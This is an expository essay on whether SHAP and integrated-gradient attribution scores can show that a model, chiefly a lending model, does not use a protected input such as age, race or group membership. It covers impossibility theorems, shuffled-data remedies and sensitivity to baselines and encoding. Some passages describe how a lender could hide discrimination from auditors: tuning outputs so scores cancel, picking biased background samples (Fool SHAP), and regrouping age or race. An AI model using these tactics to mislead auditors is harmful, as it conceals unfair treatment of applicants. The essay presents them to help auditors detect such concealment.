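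The cancellation doesn't depend on having a single baseline person either. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two yes/no inputs, using all four combinations as equally weighted background data. In one version, the model returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, the model returns −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1. For the case (1, 1), fixing the first input before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so the first input's score is zero, although it's the only input that can change the output for this case when changed alone.

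Létoffé and colleagues also object that the second input gets a score of 0.25, although changing it leaves this output at 1. This is less of a problem for an auditor, because the model does depend on the second input whenever the first is 0. The nonzero score is correct evidence of that dependence, though not evidence that the output depends on the second input in this case.

Such examples also exist among models whose output never jumps. Létoffé and colleagues constructed some with numerical inputs and the same scores, in which the output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. They argued that one can smooth such models as much as one likes without losing the effect.

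### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

The table of three models already contains the main idea of the impossibility theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved. They treat the reading of attribution scores as a hypothesis test. An auditor knows that a model belongs to some class and wants to decide between two descriptions of its behaviour:

- *H*₀: the model does not use the input, in some stated sense.
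- *H*₁: the model does use it.

The test may be any rule that takes in the scores and returns a probability of reporting "used". For example, it could report use whenever the score is further than 0.01 from zero, or it could apply a complicated formula to the scores of all inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate the rule by two worst cases. *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit *H*₀, that the rule correctly reports no use, and *sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all models that fit *H*₁, that it correctly reports use.

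An auditor who ignores the scores and reports use at random with probability *p* has sensitivity *p* and specificity 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. To be useful in the worst case, a rule must have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1.

No rule can do better on the three models in the table. The model that ignores *a* and the lending model have identical scores, so any rule based on those scores reports that *a* was used with the same probability *p* for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*. A different threshold or a statistical correction can't change this.

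Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens far more generally when inputs can take many values. Their theorem is about how the model behaves near the case, for example whether the output changes if an applicant's age changes by a few years. It requires two properties of the attribution method, completeness and linearity, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. It also makes two assumptions:

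- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood of interest. If the question concerns ages from 45 to 55, then at least some of the baseline values lie outside that range.
- The class of possible models contains simple piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of straight segments joined end to end. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

Under these conditions, Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 establish that

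sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

for every rule based on the scores. So if a rule catches every model of the *H*₁ kind with at least 90 percent probability, there are models of the *H*₀ kind that it wrongly flags with at least 90 percent probability, or as near to 90 as one likes. The result covers tests for whether the output is flat or changing near the case, and tests for whether it is rising or falling. The direction matters for *recourse*, which means telling a refused applicant what to change in order to get approval.

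### How the proof works

The proof uses only additive models, in which each input contributes its own term and there are no interactions:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

For such a model the score of input *j* is the value of its own term at the case, minus the average of that term over the baseline values:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline.

If the baseline includes points outside the neighbourhood of the case, the term's average over the baseline can change while its behaviour near the case stays the same. Raising or lowering the term at those outside points can therefore give the score any value.

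Suppose an applicant is 50 years old, the baseline applicant is 30, and the auditor wants to know whether the output depends on age between 45 and 55. The table gives the age terms of four models. Each term is linear between the listed ages.

| Model | Age 30 (baseline) | Age 45 | Age 50 (applicant) | Age 55 | Score for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flat near 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
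| B, steep near 50 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, flat near 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D, steep near 50 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Age has a score of zero in both model A and model B. Model A ignores age, but model B's output would be 0.1 higher for an otherwise identical applicant of 55 and 0.1 lower for one of 45. Age has a score of 0.3 in both C and D, although only D responds to age near 50. If we added the same terms for income and debts to all four models, those inputs would also have the same scores in all four. The full list of scores would therefore not help an auditor tell A from B or C from D.

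Model C is consistent with the Dummy axiom because it depends on age when age is between 30 and 45. But its nonzero score doesn't prove that it depends on age near the applicant. Attribution scores can produce false alarms as well as misses when used to test for local dependence.

This result depends on both assumptions. If the baseline applicant were 49 rather than 30, the score would be the difference between the model's outputs at 50 and 49. It would then depend only on the model's behaviour within the neighbourhood, and no change to the model at age 30 could alter it. If the auditor knew that the age term was a single straight line, its slope would be the score divided by the difference in age, so a score of zero would show that the model ignores age.

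With background data instead of a single baseline person, the construction has to change the model's output by more. If only a tenth of the background cases lie outside the neighbourhood, the output for those cases has to move by 1 to shift the average by 0.1. This limits how large a score one can manufacture for a model that returns a probability, since its output must stay between 0 and 1. The test still fails, because a single pair of models with the same score, one flat and one steep, is enough to defeat it.

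### Simple models and trained networks

Even a function as simple as a parabola can give a score with the wrong sign. The model *f*(*z*) = *z*² − 1.5*z* returns 0 at the baseline *z* = 0 and −0.5 at the case *z* = 1, so its only input gets a score of −0.5. An applicant who took the minus sign as a reason to lower *z* a little would do worse, because the output is rising at *z* = 1, with a slope of 0.5.

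Proposition 3.10 of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that even for very simple models, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. (The proof gives about 28.6 percent and assumes that the baseline values average zero.) This result is milder than the theorem, since a method that is wrong a quarter of the time still does better than random guessing, but it shows that errors are not limited to exotic models.

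Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on ordinary trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They computed attribution scores for twenty examples and compared what a reader would infer from the scores with how the networks behaved near those examples. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data. This fits the theory, because the theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, which measure local change directly and don't satisfy completeness.

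Bilodeau and colleagues published these experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, and twenty examples is not many. But the formulas for SHAP and integrated gradients have not changed since, and the networks were not designed to make these methods fail. More importantly, the experiments tested inferences about small changes near a case. They did not measure how often an input gets a score of zero when the network depends on it somewhere.

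### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, so it does not imply that scores are uninformative about every class, or that a typical model's scores will mislead the auditor. It also covers the scores for only one case, so it does not by itself settle what an auditor could learn from the scores of thousands of applicants. And it applies to rules that use only the scores. For an auditor who can query the model directly, Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a method based on repeated queries.

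The construction works for a protected attribute such as age, but not for one recorded as yes/no, because it needs an input with more than a few values. It has to keep the model fixed at some of those values while altering it at others. In an additive model, if *a* can only be 0 or 1 and differs between the case and the baseline, its score is the output at *a* = 1 minus the output at *a* = 0, or the reverse. That difference is the effect of changing *a*, so the score is zero only when changing *a* has no effect.

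A numerical input such as age can score zero even though the model uses it, and this can happen even in a model without interactions. For a yes/no input whose value differs from the baseline's, it can happen only if the input interacts with another, as in the lending model.

When a model has two inputs and *a* scores zero, the two effects of *a* are equal and opposite, so each is half the size of the interaction. In the lending model, the interaction is −0.4 and the effects are +0.2 and −0.2. If an auditor knew that the interaction was at most 0.02 in size, a zero would show that membership never moves the output by more than 0.01. The auditor would have to get that 0.02 limit from something other than the scores.

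### Are trained models worst cases?

A lender fits its model to repayment data and does not set out to train one like B. One could therefore reply that a zero rarely hides a real dependence in practice, even if an adversary could construct a model where it does.

For small yes/no models, we can count how often an input the model uses scores zero. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) computed exact Shapley values for every case of all 65,536 functions that take four yes/no inputs and return yes or no, treating all input combinations as equally likely. They call an input *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. In 7,800 of the functions, or 11.9 percent, a relevant input scored exactly zero for at least one case. There were 43,008 such zeros across 1,048,576 combinations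 of function and case, so they affected at most 4.1 percent of the combinations. The model depends on every relevant input, but it can also depend on inputs that aren't relevant to a given prediction, so the counts of 7,800 and 43,008 are lower bounds on how often a zero hides dependence.

The same paper also reports results for trained models, which give the reply some support. In decision trees trained on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no inputs, no relevant input scored zero in any of the 3,200 possible cases. Exhaustive enumeration had shown that functions with six yes/no inputs can produce such zeros. Six small trees are weak evidence for a general claim about trained models, but they suggest that the 11.9 percent figure, which counts every function equally, is a poor guide to how often training will produce a bad one.

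When the output can take many values, an exact cancellation is even less likely to happen by chance. If *f*(1, 1) in the lending model were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the score of *a* would be exactly 0.005, which would prove dependence. But auditors rarely treat 0.005 as a finding. They round it off or attribute it to estimation error, with some justification. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values on those 3,200 cases, the software ranked the inputs in the same order in only 3.53 percent of them. A count of exact zeros therefore underestimates how often a large dependence gives a *small* score, which is what matters in practice.

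The work of Günther and colleagues also weakens the reply, because their main result on SHAP covers good models as well as bad ones. They start with all models in a class that return the observed output for a given case, then keep only those that would also have produced the observed scores. They call the scores *informative* if the remaining set is less flexible than the original one, where flexibility means how well the best model in the set can match labels assigned by coin flips (Rademacher complexity). For decision trees of unlimited depth and inputs with a continuous range of values, SHAP scores are not informative for any tree or any case.

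The scores for a case depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one input value with the case. For an applicant with an income of exactly 41,250, those are the points with that exact income, or the applicant's exact debt, and so on. A deep tree can treat those points separately from all others, so knowing the scores doesn't limit how well some tree in the set could fit any sample of other applicants. Günther and colleagues found the same for additive models whose terms are deep trees, so a single set of scores can fail to limit the fit even when the model has no interactions.

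If the auditor knows that a tree has at most a given number of levels, SHAP scores do become informative once the sample is large enough. "Informative" here means only that the scores rule out enough models to make the class less flexible, so they may still not answer the auditor's question. For example, the lending table can be written as a tree with two levels, and its zero is still misleading.

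Enouen and Liu offer the most constructive defence of SHAP, but it doesn't establish that a score of zero for one decision means the input was not used. They proved that a version of SHAP, which fills in absent inputs with values typical for the present ones, can answer every question about a class of models exactly when the models have no interactions in a statistical sense. This result treats the score as a function over all cases. Their example is *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = cos(2π*x*₁) + sin(2π*x*₂). At *x*₁ = ¼ the first term is zero, and so is the score of *x*₁, but they point out that the function still depends on *x*₁.

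They also regard tests that compare SHAP with local slopes as badly posed, because SHAP measures the height of an input's contribution relative to an average, not its slope. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly attributes failures in general to questions that a method was not designed to answer. This is a fair defence of the formula and makes the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues less damaging to it, but it doesn't justify an auditor in reading a zero as non-use, because the formula was not designed to show whether an input was used.

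Enouen and Liu propose a practical check: train an additive model on the same data, and trust SHAP more if the additive model is as accurate as the original. On tabular data, models with few or no interactions often match the original's accuracy, but on a bird-recognition task with images, the additive model was much less accurate. The check is relevant to a lender with a yes/no column because the cancellation can't occur without interactions. But accuracy is an average over applicants, so the check can miss rare interactions. Leaving out an interaction that changes the decision for one applicant in 1,000 can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little for most comparisons to detect.

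An auditor could instead look for interactions in the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that if every input's SHAP score barely changes with the other inputs in some region, the model is nearly additive there. The mean squared error of the additive approximation is at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of inputs and ε measures how much the scores vary. With ten inputs and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which allows a typical error of 0.1, as large as the gap between the refused applicant's 0.5 and the approval threshold of 0.6. The check also needs scores for many cases, so someone who has the explanation of only one decision cannot use it.

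Finally, the idea that models are not chosen to deceive assumes that the people who choose them want accurate explanations. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a distinction between cooperative settings, where both the provider and the user of an explanation want it to be accurate, and adversarial ones, where the provider does not. For example, a company that has refused a loan has little motive to reveal the actual reason.

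A small change to the model can be enough to make the effects cancel. Suppose the lending model originally returned 0.57 for group members with short files. The score of *a* for the refused applicant would then be ½(0.17) + ½(−0.2) = −0.015. If the lender raises 0.57 to 0.6, the score becomes exactly zero. The change even looks generous, because members with short files now get loans. But the applicant with the long file still gets 0.5 and is refused, and as a non-member would still have got 0.7 and a loan.

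## Does a zero average over many decisions show that the input is not used?

A zero average over many applicants shows that the model does not use an input only if the average also covers combinations of values that are missing from the data. Otherwise, the input can score zero for every case in the dataset and still change the outputs for those cases. Averaging may still help catch a lender who tunes a model until one applicant's score is zero, because other applicants will usually have nonzero scores.

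### How people use averages

The usual summary is the mean absolute SHAP score. For input *i* and *n* cases,

average score of i = ( |φᵢ(case 1)| + … + |φᵢ(case n)| ) / n.

SHAP's *bar plot*, a standard chart in the software, ranks inputs by this average and draws at most ten bars unless the user raises the limit. In a model with 30 inputs, most may therefore not get their own bar.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list examples from science. Researchers studying wastewater treatment used the averages to choose 4 of 32 inputs for a closer look, and researchers studying ageing picked the top 20 of 48. Most of the scientists in the list did not then delete the remaining inputs. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting inputs in medical models, uses the averages in the selection itself, penalizing groups of inputs with low averages more heavily. According to *MinShap* (2026), methods that rank inputs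 by average score and apply a cut-off generally lack formal statistical guarantees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that Shapley's axioms alone don't make the scores suitable for choosing inputs.

Some researchers have used aggregate scores to judge whether a lending model relies on race. In *Countering racial discrimination in algorithmic lending*, Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023) fitted several models to 157,269 mortgage applications from New York. Race accounted for about 33 percent of the total score in a logistic regression but only 4 percent in a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). They called the random forest ethically preferable.

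However, they summed the signed scores, so positive and negative scores could cancel. In the two-input lending model, if all four kinds of applicant are equally common and also serve as the background data, group membership scores +0.05 for two kinds and −0.05 for the other two. The signed scores sum to zero, although the mean absolute score is 0.05. Whenever the inputs vary independently, each input's signed scores average zero over the background population, whatever the model does.

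The logistic regression results suggest that this matters in practice. On the smallest version of the data, the type of loan had the fourth-largest coefficient of seven, yet its scores summed to 0.33, compared with 505 for race. On a version of the data 15.6 times as large, the coefficient for race rose from 0.36 to 0.46, but its summed score fell from 505 to 96. The 4 percent for the random forest is therefore poor evidence that it made little use of race.

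Absolute values prevent this cancellation, but an average can still hide a strong effect on a small group. If race scores 0.2 for one applicant in a hundred and zero for everyone else, its average is 0.002. Giudici and Neelakantan, in *Shapley values and fairness*, looked for differences of this kind in the same mortgage data. Race ranked last of seven inputs in a random forest for all loans, with 3 percent of the total, but first in a separately trained random forest for larger loans, with 91 percent. Because they compared two models and used signed sums, the results don't show that one model's average hid an effect. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, describe a similar finding by Babaei and colleagues and call for further research to clarify which individuals are affected.

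### Zero for everyone in the data

Reporting a separate score for each group, or even each applicant, does not always solve the problem, because all the scores can be zero even when the model uses the input. This can happen with interventional SHAP, the more widely used version, which fills in absent inputs regardless of the values of the present ones. To score a 30-year-old with a short credit file, it might combine the applicant's age with a retired person's file. The score then depends partly on the model's outputs for people who are not in the data.

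The lending model gives an example. Suppose, as before, that every group member who has applied had a short file and every non-member a long one, and that there are equal numbers of both. The average output is 0.65. For a member with a short file, the calculation for *a* goes as follows:

- If *a* joins first, the average output for a member, with the file length drawn from the data, is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. This is 0.1 below 0.65.
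- If *b* joins first, the average output for a short file, with membership drawn from the data, is (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5. Adding *a* brings the output to 0.6, a rise of 0.1.

The two changes cancel only because of the outputs 0.5 and 0.4, which are for kinds of applicant that have never applied. The same cancellation happens for the non-members, so *a* scores zero for every applicant in the data.

| Applicant | In the data? | Output | Score of *a*, original data | Score of *a*, shuffled data |
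|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, short file | yes | 0.6 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Non-member, long file | yes | 0.7 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Non-member, short file | no | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Member, long file | no | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

(The last column uses background data in which all four kinds of applicant are equally common.)

The fact that *a* is discardable over the data support could justify its zeros, but that defence fails in an example constructed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Their model has two numerical inputs, and the data form a ring when plotted with input 1 on the horizontal axis. A horizontal line through the hole crosses the ring on the left and on the right, so some real cases have the same value of input 2 but different values of input 1. The model's output varies with input 1 among the cases on the ring, yet input 1 scores exactly zero at every point on the ring.

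The cancellation again depends on outputs away from the data, here in the hole and outside the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose those outputs deliberately, so we can't infer from the example how often ordinary training produces such a model. But a developer under audit could do the same. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues that an algorithm can make unfair predictions for real cases and still be rated as fair using SHAP because of its outputs for artificial cases.

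### Zero for every combination

The table also suggests a remedy, because the scores of *a* are nonzero for the two kinds of applicant that are missing from the data. The extended support, which mixes the observed values freely, contains both. Theorem 6 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues establishes that

φᵢ = 0 at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output there does not depend on input i.

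By the Dummy axiom, an input that the model ignores scores zero. An auditor needs the converse, that an input scoring zero is ignored, and it holds here because the score is zero at every combination of input values. The background data can be either the original data or the extended distribution, in which each input keeps its own frequencies but varies independently of the others. If every combination already occurs in the data, a zero score at every data point is enough.

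With two inputs, the proof takes only a few lines. Let *v*₁(*x*₁) be the average output when input 1 is fixed at *x*₁ and input 2 comes from the data, let *v*₂(*x*₂) be the reverse, and let *v*₀ be the average output over the data. Then

φ₁(x₁, x₂) = ½[v₁(x₁) − v₀] + ½[f(x₁, x₂) − v₂(x₂)].

If this is zero everywhere, then

f(x₁, x₂) = v₂(x₂) + v₀ − v₁(x₁).

Averaging both sides over the values of input 2 in the data turns the left side into *v*₁(*x*₁) and the right side into a constant minus *v*₁(*x*₁). So *v*₁(*x*₁) is half that constant for every *x*₁. Since it can't vary with input 1, *f* can't either.

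Bhattacharjee and colleagues write the score as *A* − *B*, where *A* averages the outputs after input *i* is added and *B* averages those before. *B* cannot vary with input *i*. If the score is zero everywhere, *A* equals *B*, so *A* can't vary with input *i* either. The hard part of the proof is showing that *A* determines *f* completely, so *f* can't vary with input *i* if *A* doesn't.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns the scores for a single case. In the earlier example, age scored zero for a 50-year-old in both models, although only model A ignored age. Scoring a 45-year-old as well would have told the models apart, because age would score 0 in model A and −0.1 in model B. If a model uses an input, that input must have a nonzero score somewhere on the extended support, but an auditor who checks only one point may miss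 it.

In practice, an auditor can sample from the extended distribution by shuffling the data:

1. Put each column of the dataset in a random order, independently of the other columns.
2. Compute the scores for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled rows as background data too.
3. Average the absolute scores of the input in question.

Shuffling keeps every age in the age column and every income in the income column, but assigns them to different people. It requires no change to the SHAP software. In the lending example, it produces all four kinds of applicant in roughly equal numbers, and the average score of *a* rises from 0 to about 0.05.

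### People who cannot exist

Many of the shuffled rows combine traits that no real person would have. Mase and colleagues mention people who graduated from high school before they were born, and residents of Idaho who also live in Los Angeles County. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, add retired children. Such cases don't appear in a model's training data, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

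These extra cases can't weaken the evidence from an exact zero, because they only add places where dependence could show up. But they can produce false alarms. Mase and colleagues give an example with three yes/no inputs where seven of the eight combinations are equally common and (1, 1, 0) is impossible. One of their models returns 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for everything else, so it returns 0 for every real person. After shuffling, the impossible combination makes up about 8 percent of the rows, and each input gets an average score of about 0.09. An auditor who took these scores as evidence that the inputs affect real decisions would be wrong.

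If an average is nonzero, the auditor should check which rows produced it and whether such people could exist. A lender doesn't have to worry about an impossible combination, such as a retired child. But a group member with a long credit file could apply tomorrow, even if none has so far.

Borgonovo and colleagues prefer to avoid unrealistic rows, so their methods change an input only to values that are plausible given the other inputs. This reduces false alarms but gives up the guarantee for the extended support. In the lending example, file length determines membership in the current data, so a method that respects this relationship would never change *a* on its own. It would assign no importance to *a*, however the model treated a member with a long file.

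### What a small average allows an auditor to say

Exact zeros are rare in practice, so auditors need to know what a small average implies. Theorem 11 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues covers models whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the average absolute score of input *i* over the extended distribution is at most ε, then some model *g* that ignores input *i* satisfies

average of (f − g)² ≤ d²ε,

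where *d* is the number of inputs and the average on the left is also over the extended distribution. The auditor can then say that the lender's model is close to one that doesn't use the input. The factor *d*² comes from the step in the proof that recovers *f* from *A*, which can magnify a typical error by up to *d*.

This bound is weak unless ε is tiny. A model that ignores every input and always returns 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so its average squared error is at most 0.25. The auditor therefore learns nothing new from the theorem unless *d*²ε is below 0.25. With 20 inputs, ε must be below 0.0006. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04, which allows a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.2. An error of that size could turn many refusals into approvals.

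The proof contains a much better bound. It first shows that

average of (f − g)² ≤ d² × average of φᵢ²,

and only then replaces the squared scores with absolute ones, which are larger because all scores lie between −1 and 1. An auditor who averages the squares can skip this last step. The table shows what each version requires for a typical error of at most 0.05.

| Number of inputs | Mean absolute score must be at most | Or root-mean-square score at most |
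|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000625 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.0000028 | 0.0017 |

In the lending model with shuffled data, every score of *a* has magnitude 0.05. The published bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which allows a typical error of 0.45. The bound with squares is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, which allows a typical error of 0.1. The second figure is exact, because the closest model that ignores membership returns 0.5 for short files and 0.6 for long ones, and is off by 0.1 for everyone.

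Squaring the scores before averaging them also shows whether a small average comes from many small scores or a few large ones. Suppose a model has 20 inputs and the forbidden one has a mean absolute score of 0.0001. If its absolute score is 0.0001 in every case, the bound on the typical error is 0.002. If its absolute score is 0.1 in one case in 1,000 and zero in the rest, the mean is the same, but the bound rises to about 0.06.

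Even with a typical error of 0.05, *f* and *g* can differ by 0.1 or more in up to a quarter of the shuffled rows.

These results assume exact scores, which take too long to compute when there are many inputs. KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, tries a random sample of groups of inputs and fits a linear regression to the resulting outputs. The regression coefficients serve as the scores. Theorem 12 extends the guarantee to KernelSHAP on shuffled data:

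average of (f − g)² < d²(ε + η),

where ε is now the average absolute KernelSHAP score and η is the gap between the average computed from the sample and its value with unlimited data. The guarantee doesn't require KernelSHAP to approximate the true Shapley values well, which is useful because its accuracy is hard to establish.

The weak point is that an auditor doesn't know how large η is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research that found fast convergence in practice, but Musco and Witter say in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2025) that they know of no strong guarantee for KernelSHAP with a limited number of model evaluations. With 20 inputs, an η of only 0.001 adds 0.4 to the bound, which makes the bound useless even if the computed average is zero.

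Both theorems are also limited because they measure closeness over the shuffled rows, where combinations of inputs that occur among real applicants may be rare. For example, a model might have a forbidden yes/no input *a* and nine permitted yes/no inputs that always agree with one another among real applicants. Yes and no are equally common for every input, and *a* is unrelated to the other nine. When the nine agree, the model returns 0.75 for members and 0.25 for non-members. Otherwise it returns 0.5.

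Membership therefore changes the output by 0.5 for every real applicant. After shuffling, however, the nine inputs agree in only one row in 256, and the average score of *a* is about 0.001. This is consistent with the theorem, because with ten inputs its bound is about 0.1, which allows a typical error of about 0.3. But an auditor who treated 0.001 as negligible would miss an effect on every real applicant.

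For this model, the average over the original data is 0.15, so the ordinary method works much better than shuffling. For the ring, the average over the original data is zero, and only the average over the shuffled data reveals the dependence. An auditor who wants to use SHAP should therefore compute both. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating inputs, though. An auditor who can query the model on shuffled rows can also change the forbidden input directly and compare the outputs.

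## How far do scores depend on the baseline, the encoding and the random seed?

Changing the baseline, the encoding or the random seed can change an auditor's finding even when the model and the applicant stay the same. In the two-input lending model, the refused group member with a long credit file scores zero for membership against one baseline and −0.2 against another. Grouping an input's values can also shrink its score, as can an unlucky random sample of background data. Retraining can change which inputs the model itself depends on.

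### One applicant, four baselines

The lending model has only four possible baselines, so we can list all the scores for this applicant.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of *a* | Score of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, short file | 0.4 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Non-member, long file | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Member, short file | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Member, long file | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0 |

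In the first row, *a* scores zero because a bonus for members with short files cancels a penalty for members with long ones. In the third and fourth rows, it scores zero because the applicant and the baseline are both members, and an input with the same value in both always scores zero. Anyone who can choose the baseline can therefore produce a zero for any forbidden input of any model.

The second baseline differs from the applicant only in membership, so −0.2 is the effect of membership on this applicant. One nonzero score is enough to prove dependence, so the zeros in the other rows don't weaken this evidence.

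With background data instead of a single baseline, the interventional score is the average of the scores against each background case, so for this applicant

score of a = −0.2 × (share of non-members with long files in the background data).

When the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the background data, the score is −0.05. If the lender instead uses only approved applicants, half of them members with short files and half non-members with long files, the score is −0.1. If the lender uses only refused applicants, the score is zero, because none of them is a non-member with a long file. Membership will therefore always look irrelevant here if a refused applicant is compared only with other refused applicants, even though that comparison sounds reasonable.

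A lender can also choose background cases that lower the score of a protected input. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes Fool SHAP, a method by Laberge and colleagues that does this with a biased sample that stays close to the original data. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the background cases independently of the lender.

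A feature's scores shrink when applicants and background cases share the same value, even if the background sample was chosen honestly. In a simpler model, membership always lowers the output by 0.2. If 10 percent of the background cases are members, a member scores −0.18 for membership, because only the 90 percent who are non-members contribute, and a non-member scores +0.02. If 10 percent of applicants are also members, the mean absolute score is 0.036, although changing membership would move every applicant's output by 0.2.

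A baseline that shares some of a refused applicant's values is useful for telling them what to change, and Sundararajan and Najmi recommend it for that purpose. The applicant can get a high school diploma but can't get younger, so a baseline of the same age assigns the whole score to things the applicant could change. The explanation therefore gives no evidence about whether the model uses age. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and they suggest averaging over random baselines when no single one is compelling.

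*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the baseline among five choices that determine what a score means, and recommends that researchers report it with their results. In an audit, reporting the baseline would at least let a reader notice when it has the same value for the forbidden feature as the applicant.

### Baselines for images

A pixel has no natural "absent" value, so people who explain image models have to invent one, often by using a black image as the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no score to the black parts of a killer whale, even though they are part of the animal the model has to recognise. A black marking on an X-ray would score zero for the same reason. Outside images, a baseline of zero would give no score to a patient's blood sugar if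 it were zero, although that level would be fatal.

The alternative baselines also have weaknesses. A blurred copy of the image gives little weight to pixels that resemble their neighbours. With random noise, some baseline pixels happen to match the image and score close to zero. Averaging over many noise images or training images keeps a pixel from scoring near zero just because it matches one baseline, but it takes more computation.

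To compare these baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in 1,000 images and measured how far the model's output fell. Uniform noise and training images did better than most of the other baselines, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. Sturmfels and colleagues reached no conclusion about which baseline was best.

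*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) showed that this difficulty affects such tests generally. It ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the ranking changed with the values that replaced the deleted pixels. The choice of replacement also matters in a linear model, where the output is a sum of terms *wᵢxᵢ*. Replacing *xᵢ* with zero removes *wᵢxᵢ* from the output, so the test favours methods that score inputs by *wᵢxᵢ*, such as integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Adding random noise to *xᵢ* changes the output in proportion to *wᵢ*, so the test favours plain gradients. A black pixel (*xᵢ* = 0) with a large weight scores zero with integrated gradients but high with plain gradients.

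Picard and colleagues wanted a baseline that removed information from an image without making it look unlike anything in the training data. None of the existing baselines they tested did both. For most of them, the model confidently classified the baseline image itself as some object, so they were not neutral starting points. They then designed a separate baseline for each model, which improved the trade-off without eliminating it.

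Recent experiments still find that the choice of baseline has large effects. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a quality measure for standard integrated gradients rose from 0.156 with a black baseline to 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image. The paper's own variant stayed between 0.314 and 0.345, which suggests that a different path can reduce the dependence on the baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested another variant on two image models. Plain colours gave similar results to black. Uniform noise made the scores 31 percent worse at locating the object in one model but gave the best result of any baseline in the other. An auditor therefore can't assume that a baseline chosen on one model will suit another.

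### Grouping and recoding an input

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the same scores whether age is in years or months. But grouping ages into ranges can change the scores, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues found with a model that predicts whether people in Virginia earn more than $50,000. For one person, age in years had the largest score of any input, 0.99. They then sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median for its range. With the same model, age's score fell to 0.37 and its rank fell to fifth.

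Grouping values can shrink a feature's score by giving the applicant and the baseline the same value. Suppose a model rates a 30-year-old applicant at 0.3 and an otherwise identical 45-year-old at 0.6. With the 45-year-old as the baseline, age scores −0.3. If the lender replaces both ages with 40, the median for everyone under 50, age scores zero, even though the model still rates 30-year-olds lower than 45-year-olds when given their actual ages.

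A lender can search for the age ranges that best hide the model's use of age. Hwang, Bell and colleagues used an optimisation program to move the boundaries between ranges and push age as far down the ranking as possible. They also checked how often the new scores still added up to the model's original decision. On the income data, they did so for 88.6 percent of people with two age ranges and 94.6 percent with seven. Race was easier to disguise. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people in one category brought the score for race close to zero, and the scores still matched the original decision for 98 percent of people.

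An auditor can detect this by comparing the sum of the scores with the model's exact output for the original record. In the example with ages 30 and 45, the scores would add up to the output for a 40-year-old, which probably differs from the output for the original record. But this check requires the original records, and Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied a scenario in which the auditor receives only the processed data.

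In other experiments, they grouped the ages before training a new model, and age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. These results are weaker evidence against SHAP, because a model that receives only broad age ranges may really use age less, in which case the lower score is correct.

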